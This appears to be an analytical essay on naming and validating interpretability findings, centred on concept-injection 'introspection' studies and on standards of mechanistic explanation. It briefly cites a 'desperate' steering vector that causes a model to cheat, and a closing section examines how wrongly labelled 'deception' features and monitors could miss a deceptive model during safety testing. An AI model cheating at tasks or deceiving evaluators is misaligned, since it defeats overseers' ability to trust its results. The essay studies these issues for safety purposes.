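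The team tested this by returning the gates to their normal values during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their weakened values without an injection, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are necessary for most of the effect and sufficient for part of it. The 200 features that most favoured "yes" made no measurable difference, which is further evidence against a simple bias towards yes.

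A single transcoder feature can't produce the upside-down V alone, so earlier parts of the network must contribute. The team looked for features that became steadily more active as the injection grew stronger and whose output would suppress the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and called them "evidence carriers". Some matched the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept was "granite". Others responded to interjections or informal changes of subject. When the team returned all the carriers for the leading gate to their normal values, that gate's activation rose from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950.

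The injected "bread" vector activates features for food and various more general features in the next few layers. These features suppress the gates from layer 45 onwards, which normally support "no", so the model can answer "yes". This is a mechanism in Machamer and colleagues' sense because it has parts, an activity (suppression) and an order in which the parts act. However, attention layers also seem to help carry the signal, and the team could not say how. The upside-down V is much weaker in the base model, so training seems to build the gates, but nobody has traced how.

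Identifying the injected concept relies mostly on other parts of the model. To measure identification separately, the team started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let the model name the concept. Identification improved the later they injected the vector, whereas detection was best in the middle layers. Returning the gates to normal cut detection by about three-quarters but correct identification by only about a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

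### Two new placeholders

"Evidence carrier" and "gate" are themselves placeholders. The team chose the carriers by their correlations with injection strength, detection and naming, and by their effect on the gates. A feature for geological terms presumably has another function in ordinary text about rocks, and counts as "evidence" only because of how the gates respond to it. Nobody has described how so many weak signals combine, and resetting the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. "Evidence carrier" therefore describes the collective role of a very large number of features better than it describes any one of them.

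The leading gate changes gradually, although the word "gate" suggests something that is either open or shut. Its activation falls as injection strength rises (a correlation of −0.85) and is only weakly correlated with detection (−0.23). It is somewhat suppressed even for "monuments", a concept that Gemma never detected. Many gates are also active just before or within negative answers to questions in ordinary text, so "default-no features" would describe them more literally. That name would also prompt readers to ask whether the gates are specific to introspection.

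A second team has since used the same word for different parts. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that transcoders only approximate a model's own computation, and that Macar and colleagues relied on another language model to judge the replies. In their own task, the prompt lists ten words, and the researcher injects a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with a position or "none". The first token of the answer determines the score, so no judge is needed.

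Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The models correctly identified where a concept had been injected in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures come from the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so they overstate how well the models would do with concepts in general. Llama also reported a position in 37% of trials without an injection.

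In each model, the team found a set of 32 "gate heads", attention heads in the middle layers whose outputs affected whether the model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model reported the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

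| | Macar and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the model | Is there an injected thought, and what is it about? | Which of ten positions changed, if any? |
| What "gate" refers to | Feed-forward features that favour "no" | Attention heads that affect whether the model reports a position |
| Effect of an injection on the gates | Suppresses them | Changes their output in a way that favours a report |
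| The other named parts | Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers | One or two router heads |

The two circuits probably don't conflict. In the first task, the injection continues through the reply, so the disturbance is already present where the model answers. In the second, attention has to carry information about the disturbance from one of ten earlier positions. The second study replicates the general idea that one group of components controls whether a model reports a change and another supplies the details. It doesn't replicate the first study's circuit, though the use of "gate" in both could easily suggest that it does.

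### Injected or merely unusual

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access: nobody could find the answer from the input alone. Some other tests fail this condition. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' activations, but a simple classifier that saw only the input word vectors did at least as well. Concept injection meets the condition because injecting a concept doesn't change the input text.

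The second condition is that the report must come from a representation *about* another representation. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector passes a threshold. Such a program could detect injections reliably without monitoring its state in any interesting sense, so accuracy can't show that this condition holds.

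In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it, but nobody alters the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections with few false positives, often classified these trials as injections too. This result isn't very damaging, because the only other answer was that nothing had happened, and the prompt had in a sense put a thought into the model. The team then added a third answer for manipulation through the text. Llama still chose injection too often and performed near chance, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed when it had three options.

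Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They don't claim to have shown that models cannot introspect. They note that a system might know what it is representing without knowing where the representation came from. They also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection is not an alternative to introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects a change inside itself has introspective access, provided its report is grounded and internal and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Lindsey's text supports them, since he allowed that a model might recognise only that a thought was unusual in its context. The two sides agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether a model is introspecting if it notices an irregularity in its own state but can't tell it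 from one in the text. Zou and colleagues did not include a gaslight condition, so their experiments don't answer that part of the objection.

### How easy the information is to find

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues raise a different doubt, about how much a model must do to report correctly. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. They also trained a linear probe to find the answer in the model's activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of the base stage, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

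Even in a network with random weights, the probe found the sentence with 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% when the team shuffled the labels. A disturbance thus leaves a trace in later activations simply because of how a transformer is built, though the model still has to learn to use that trace. Heap and colleagues similarly found that random networks produced well-labelled features.

This makes successful localisation weaker evidence of self-knowledge. If a linear probe can read the answer almost perfectly, the model may need only a short route from the trace to a number, with no general ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the same trace as the probe. The comparison is also uneven, since they trained the probe on 288 labelled examples and gave the model none. The result also depends heavily on the injection layer. When they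 injected the vector after layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

A base model's success at locating injections is compatible with the finding that the ability to detect them comes from preference training. Base models failed the yes-or-no task by giving false positives, which are impossible when the model has to choose one of nine sentences. Rubin and colleagues make no claim about when yes-or-no detection emerges.

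A model can also fail to report an injected state that is easy to detect and affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could read at the point where the answer forms. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, none of the study's methods produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

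### What the circuit does to the name

A general bias towards answering yes could have explained the original result, and researchers would then have had to drop the name "introspective awareness". The circuit makes that explanation unlikely for Gemma3-27B. The model's reports depend on a specific pathway that responds to injections and that training helped to build, so the name has something real to refer to.

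"Introspective awareness" doesn't describe the finding very well, because it covers two abilities, detecting an injected thought and identifying it, that mostly depend on different parts of the model. The circuit explains a good deal about detection but little about identification, which may be mainly an ordinary effect of steering. Lindsey's success rate combined the two, so it could not show whether a model was fairly good at one and poor at the other. A claim that a model has "introspective awareness" of an injected thought is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the ability.

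"Anomaly detection" would be a better name for the first. It fits the guesses of "apple", the gaslight results and the gates' response to disturbances in opposite directions. But it is also too broad, because a general anomaly detector should detect any large enough disturbance. At the same layer and strength, Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments". Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when Lindsey made them much larger than usual, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. In Gemma, concepts that were easier to detect also tended to be easier for the model to put into words.

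No one has shown that the gates respond to anomalies in a prompt. Singh and colleagues and Macar and colleagues both worked with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, so a researcher could test this by giving that model the gaslight prompt and recording the leading gate's activity. If the prompt suppressed the gate as an injection does, "anomaly detection" would describe the circuit as well as the model's answers. If the gate stayed active while the model still reported an injection, the false reports would have some other cause, and the gaslight result would reveal little about this circuit.

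Until then, "injection detection" is the safest name, because it claims no more than the experiments tested. That name would probably have led to the same search for a circuit, but it might not have led researchers to look for a representation of the model's own state. Lindsey's fourth criterion requires such a representation, and there is still no direct evidence of one. The carriers respond to the disturbance and the gates support "no", but nobody has found a part that represents "a thought about bread" as opposed to bread. The threshold program that Singh and colleagues describe is much simpler than this circuit, but on present evidence the two could differ only in complexity.

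The name "introspective awareness" can also lead readers to extend the result to other kinds of self-report, such as a model's account of how it reached an answer. Macar and colleagues say they don't know whether their mechanism plays any part in those. The mechanism may not even explain the other abilities that Lindsey included under the name. For example, a different layer matters most when Claude decides whether it meant to say "bread", and nobody has traced the circuit for that.

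## Proposed standards for moving from a name to a mechanism

Whether the partial circuit in Gemma explains "introspective awareness" depends on what an explanation has to contain. Philosophers, psychologists and interpretability researchers have proposed at least five answers. Some require an explanation to identify the real parts and what they do. Others would accept one that breaks the ability into simpler abilities, gives reliable control, makes correct predictions, or helps with a practical task. Interpretability researchers have no settled way to choose. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, says the field's main problems include the lack of accepted measures of whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful.

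### Real parts and activities

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and the links between the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. Hodgkin and Huxley's gating variable *n* would have failed this standard in 1952, because nobody could say what it corresponded to.

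Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define their field in similar terms. They require an explanation to have four properties:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a word from the network's probabilities.
- Ontic: it refers to real things inside the network, not convenient fictions.
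- Causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: it yields predictions that researchers can test, as the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it.

They also separate two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match too. Explanatory faithfulness requires the activations s_i that the explanation predicts at layer i to be close to the actual activations x_i, at every layer and for all the inputs under study.

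Suppose a network adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One researcher thinks it adds them one at a time, and another thinks it multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both predict the output 5,050, but the first expects running totals such as 4,950 along the way, and the second expects 10,100. The best argument for the strict standard is that the two procedures would fail in different circumstances, and nobody can tell from correct outputs alone which one the network uses.

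Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a similar standard to the word "represents", using three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that patching them into a run where the property is absent can make the model act as though it were present. Quirke's experiments show why this last condition matters, since several attention heads passed versions of the first two but failed to transfer anything specific.

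Almost no account of a language model meets the strict standard. Even for induction heads, researchers have traced the full mechanism only in very small models. The Gemma circuit is missing the attention layers, so the strict standard would put it in the same class as names with no circuit behind them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this result by letting the required precision depend on the researcher's purpose, but then researchers can't tell from the definition alone which gaps are small enough to ignore. They also acknowledge that the whole project depends on a conjecture, which they don't argue for, that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour.

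### Simpler abilities

In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins used an assembly line to illustrate a less demanding kind of explanation. A factory can make a complicated product because each station does one limited job and the stations work in a set order. To explain the factory's ability, one lists the smaller abilities and shows how they combine. The list doesn't have to specify whether a person or a machine does each job.

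Lederman and Mahowald explained the guesses of "apple" this way without needing a circuit, by splitting introspection into detection and identification.

Cummins held that breaking an ability into smaller ones explains more when the smaller abilities are simpler than the original and different in kind. This standard guards against empty names such as an "instinct of pugnacity", which fails as an explanation of fighting because it is the same ability under another name.

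Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2011 that a psychological model can explain behaviour even if its components don't line up with separate parts of the brain. An advantage of such explanations is that they can apply to systems that differ internally. Detection and identification were separable in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, although nobody has shown that the three models share a circuit.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in the same year that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. If a system has a set of smaller abilities, some of its parts must exercise them. Until researchers find those parts, they can't tell the correct analysis from one that would merely produce the same behaviour. The two accounts of the sum from 1 to 100 are both good functional analyses, but at most one is true of the network. This is a serious objection to treating a functional analysis as final, but not to making one.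 In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research misleading. They recommend studying edge cases, patterns of breakdown and other behavioural signatures of particular algorithms, because these suggest where to look for a mechanism and rule out some candidates.

### A reliable means of control

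James Woodward, whose account of causation many philosophers of mechanism have adopted, describes causal relations as those "potentially exploitable for the purposes of manipulation and control". A variable can therefore appear in an explanation if changing it changes the outcome and this relation holds over some range of changes and circumstances, even if nobody knows what the variable consists of.

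Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* gives an example of what this requirement excludes. A nerve cell releases neurotransmitter when neurotransmitter from another cell reaches it. If the arrival also made the receiving cell's membrane vibrate slightly, and the vibration affected nothing else, a model could predict the release from the vibration and always be right. But shaking the membrane directly would not trigger a release, so the vibration would not be a cause.

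This standard suits interpretability because researchers can change any activation by an exact amount and repeat the experiment as often as they like. It also allows for partial knowledge. The "desperate" vector qualifies as a cause of cheating over the range of strengths that Sofroniew and colleagues tested, even though nobody knows which components read it.

However, a manipulation may activate a pathway that the network never uses on its own. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about this. One group warned in 2023 that some interventions can activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent the mechanism. A second group replied that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states what it wants an explanation for. That is reasonable for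 an engineer who plans to keep steering the model, but people who use a name such as "desperation" usually mean it to describe the model when nobody is steering it.

Successful control also gives no reason to prefer the name "desperate" to "direction 14".

### A network of predictions

Psychologists have long had to justify names for things they could not observe directly, and many adopted a method from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Meehl had helped to draw the distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs seven years earlier. The 1955 paper addresses how to show that a test measures an attribute, such as anxiety, when no other measure is good enough to check the test against.

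Their solution was to state what else should be true if the name is right. A construct belongs to a network of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. A construct with no connection to anything observable is not admissible.

In their example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the only aim is to predict sweating, that figure is enough. But if a researcher claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. These results support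 calling X a measure of anxiety proneness. X also has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which counts against the critic's reading because a measure of ambition should correlate with them.

A name needs predictions of no effect as well as predictions of an effect. A correlation can also be too strong. An intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with children's ages would be suspect, because it would measure little except age. For the "desperate" vector, the predictions might be that activity rises as a task becomes hopeless, falls when a solution appears, and stays the same when the task merely gets longer. If activity rose equally in all long tasks, "late in a long task" would be a better name.

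Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how far a test measures a construct instead of declaring it valid or invalid. For example, if scores on a creativity test correlate at 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share of the variation is 0.60², or 36%. Together, these limits put that share between 36% and 84%. Few published feature labels come with even a rough range like this.

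The method also explains how a name can stop depending on the evidence first used to justify it. People first called things hot because of how they felt. Mercury thermometers agreed only roughly with touch but gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points. Kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands when heated. People now trust a thermometer even when a room feels warmer than the reading.

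When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Researchers may revise the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl require them to check the revision on new data, normally before publishing it. By this rule, the idea that subtracting the "nervous" vector removes inhibition still needs such a check.

One weakness of the method is that people must accept the same network before they can agree on the result. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists who study aggressiveness. If only one of them counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness, the same evidence may convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Singh and colleagues and Zou and colleagues are in much the same position over "introspection".

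A larger limitation for anyone who wants a mechanism is that a construct can have a rich and well-tested network while nobody knows how it works. Cronbach and Meehl were content with this, and described attempts to identify psychological constructs with genetic or biochemical ones as a minor part of the work of their time. Their method can show that a name is right, but researchers need other experiments to trace the parts of the mechanism.

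### Help with a real task

Some interpretability researchers have argued since 2025 for judging explanations by what people can do with them. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches the network's one true structure. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) treat practical use as one test among several. They consider it most demanding when a method has to compete with the best alternatives on real tasks that were not chosen to suit it.

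This standard is attractive because it makes self-deception harder. Someone who finds a label plausible can usually think of an experiment it will pass, but it is much harder to accidentally beat an ordinary classifier at catching errors. Sharkey and colleagues report that interpretability methods have not proved consistently useful in such comparisons.

Success at a task may have nothing to do with the name, though. Tatsat and Shater's monitor, for example, would make the same predictions with different labels. Crediting the label would require a task that people do better with the right labels than with shuffled ones, such as finding out why the monitor raised a false alarm.

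Failure to be useful also does not show that a name is wrong. Researchers understand induction in small transformers about as well as they understand anything in a neural network, whether or not this helps anyone build a better product. Sharkey and colleagues recognise that research on convenient small models may produce true statements of no immediate use, and that research that only has to show some usefulness may favour methods that work on easy tasks.

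### Whether the search has an end

All five standards would be easier to apply if each behaviour had one correct explanation, because researchers could stop once they found it. Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search almost completely.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR ("exclusive or"). XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

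Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. Their causal test required that changing a step in the algorithm always have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed, in a total of 159 different placements.

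The problem was worse in larger networks. In networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These results are less damaging to research on language models than they look. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong account has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four functions. They also count two accounts as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, although a network with spare capacity might run it in both. They acknowledge that large transformers may behave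 differently, but reasonably ask anyone who thinks so to show why.

The results rule out the common argument that a circuit must be *the* mechanism because it reproduces the behaviour and passes causal tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. Even if they are right, the tests that Méloux and colleagues applied could not have picked it out. Preferring the simplest circuit would not solve the problem either, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out as well as what it includes.

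Supporters of the strict standard want explanations to describe real causes, the proper parts and the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall argues that these demands remain "promissory notes", because nobody has specified them well enough to exclude obviously bad explanations.

Her example is a model that divides a neuron into four large chunks from end to end. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitter. Every statement in this model is true and causal, yet the model explains very little. Craver requires real parts to be detectable by several independent methods, possible to manipulate, present under normal conditions and stable in their properties. Quarter-neurons pass all of these tests, as well as his more elaborate test that changing the part must change the whole and vice versa. Without a way to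 recognise proper parts, nobody can say which level of detail lies just below the phenomenon.

A researcher could divide a language model's layers into four equal blocks and call them the "reading", "understanding", "planning" and "writing" blocks. Many experiments would seem to support these names, because each block affects the next and removing any of them would probably ruin the output.

Franklin-Hall rejects one possible reply, that the proper parts are those that scientists accept as parts. She considers this giving up, because it describes what scientists do without explaining why they are right to do it. She concludes that supporters of the mechanistic approach have yet to complete it, not that the approach is mistaken.

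Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one, and the level they choose depends on the question. On this view, it isn't necessarily a problem that sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide a concept into different numbers of features.

Some divisions are still better than others. Someone who wants to stop a neuron releasing neurotransmitter can learn from the usual account that blocking the calcium channels at its far end should work. From an account that divides the neuron into quarters, they can learn only to do something to one of the quarters. A division is better when it helps answer more of the questions people have, which is a weaker claim than that nature is really divided that way. An explanation can therefore be complete only relative to a question.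 "How does Gemma detect an injected thought?" could have a complete answer at the level of features while "Why did training produce the gates?" remained open.

### How hard a test should be

Under any standard, researchers need to know how much a successful test should raise their confidence in a name. Sharkey and colleagues divide explaining a network into three steps: splitting it into components, describing what each component does, and checking the descriptions. They consider a description only a hypothesis until someone has checked it, and write that confusing hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in the field.

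The proposed standards include several checks. Researchers can use a description to predict when a component will be active, what will happen if they remove it, or where the model will make unusual mistakes. They can replace the component with a simple handmade version, as one group did with the neurons that detect curves in an image network. They can also test an interpretability method on a small network whose algorithm they wrote themselves, so they know the right answer.

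Sharkey and colleagues add that if two methods give different descriptions, the hypothesis has failed and researchers must go back to an earlier step. This is a little too strict because, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, one of the methods may be wrong instead.

These checks are not equally informative, because wrong labels pass some of them much more easily than others. Suppose that a researcher has 100 labels, of which 20 are right, so that the chance of any one being right is 0.2. In a lenient test, 90% of right labels pass, but so do 45% of wrong ones. In a severe test, only 60% of right labels pass, but just 5% of wrong ones do. If p is the starting probability, a the pass rate for right labels and b the pass rate for wrong ones, then

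probability that a label is right after passing = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

| | Lenient test | Severe test |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels that pass | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Wrong labels that pass | 36 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Chance of being right after passing | 18/54 = 0.33 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Chance of being right after failing | 2/46 = 0.04 | 8/84 = 0.10 |

Right labels pass the lenient test more often than the severe one, but passing it provides much weaker support. A label that passes the lenient test is still twice as likely to be wrong as right. The strength of the support depends on the ratio of a to b, which is 2 for the lenient test and 12 for the severe one. A researcher who reports only that a right label would be expected to pass has left out b, which is needed to calculate this ratio.

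Tests of a label vary in severity. A label such as "references to coffee" will often pass if the researcher checks it only on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, even if it doesn't describe the weaker activations. Testing the feature on "coffin" is more severe because a feature for the letters "coff" would activate, showing that the label is wrong.

Passing several lenient tests can be as strong evidence for a label as passing one severe test. A label that passes four independent tests of the lenient kind has a 0.8 chance of being right. Independent here means that a wrong label which passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. Four experiments on the same prompts usually aren't independent, because they share any flaws in those prompts. Cronbach and Meehl similarly give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to predictions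 about similar ones.

The severe test discards eight of the 20 right labels, and failing it is less conclusive than failing the lenient test, as the last row of the table shows. A sensible procedure would therefore use easy, lenient tests to discard labels and keep severe tests for labels on which an argument depends. It would treat a failed severe test as a reason for doubt rather than a refutation, as with the attention heads that failed to transfer a computation.

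### When a label informs a safety decision

A wrong label in an exploratory study may waste a few days of a researcher's time. It can do much more harm when a company cites the labelled feature in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Cronbach and Meehl drew this distinction for psychological tests. A test's developer may keep working on it after a disappointing result, on the theory that the test is right and the psychology wrong. For practitioners, the burden of proof is on the test. Until there is evidence that the test is valid, they may use it to suggest ideas, which they then confirm by other means, but not as "a basis for terminal decisions".

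It also matters whether people use the label to raise an alarm or to give reassurance. If a feature labelled "deception" becomes active, someone can read the transcript, and a wrong label wastes their time. But if the feature stays inactive and the company takes this as evidence of honesty, it may not investigate further, and a wrong label could go unnoticed.

An invented example shows how much of the risk can come from the label. Before looking at the feature, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model was deceptive during a safety test. If the label is right, the feature is active in 95% of deceptive cases. If the model was honest, or if the label is wrong, the feature is silent 95% of the time. The company looks, and the feature is silent:

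| Chance that the label is right | Chance that the model was deceptive |
|---|---|
| 0.33 (after the lenient test) | 7.1% |
| 0.75 (after the severe test) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.6% |

If the label has passed only the lenient test, the feature's silence barely changes the estimate. Even after the severe test, the remaining risk is about five times as high as it would be if the label were certain. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the label is wrong. A feature that never missed a real case of deception would lower the risk only from 3.1% to 2.7%, whereas raising confidence in the label to 95% would lower it to 1.1%. In this example, the company should test the label further before it tries to improve the detector.

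Some of these tests should use cases where the feature should not activate. A feature for the model's own deception should not activate when the model honestly describes someone else's lie or writes a villain's dialogue at a user's request. The emotion vectors responded to characters as readily as to the assistant, so a label could realistically be wrong in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers who want to detect deception also have to decide what deception is and whether current models have the mental states it requires. Without addressing these questions, a company can't know which cases should activate the feature.

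The inactivity of a deception feature is reassuring only if the feature was active in cases where the model was known to deceive, on prompts like those the model will receive in use. If the company has no such cases, the feature's inactivity is weak evidence, however sensible its label sounds.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the required precision rises with the stakes. A rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a critical system needs a much more exact one. They also warn that an explanation of a model may not cover the system built around it. A released product may include search tools, several sampled answers or a group of models working together, and any of these can produce behaviour that can't be seen in the features of a single model.

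A company deciding whether to release a model can test how much its decision depends on a feature's label by replacing the label with a number, as McDermott recommended for programs. Suppose a safety report says that the "deception" feature was inactive, and the company changes this to "feature 20,417 was inactive". If the other evidence still justifies release, a wrong label would do little harm. If the case for release becomes much weaker, the company is relying on the word "deception", and the report should include the tests that support that label.
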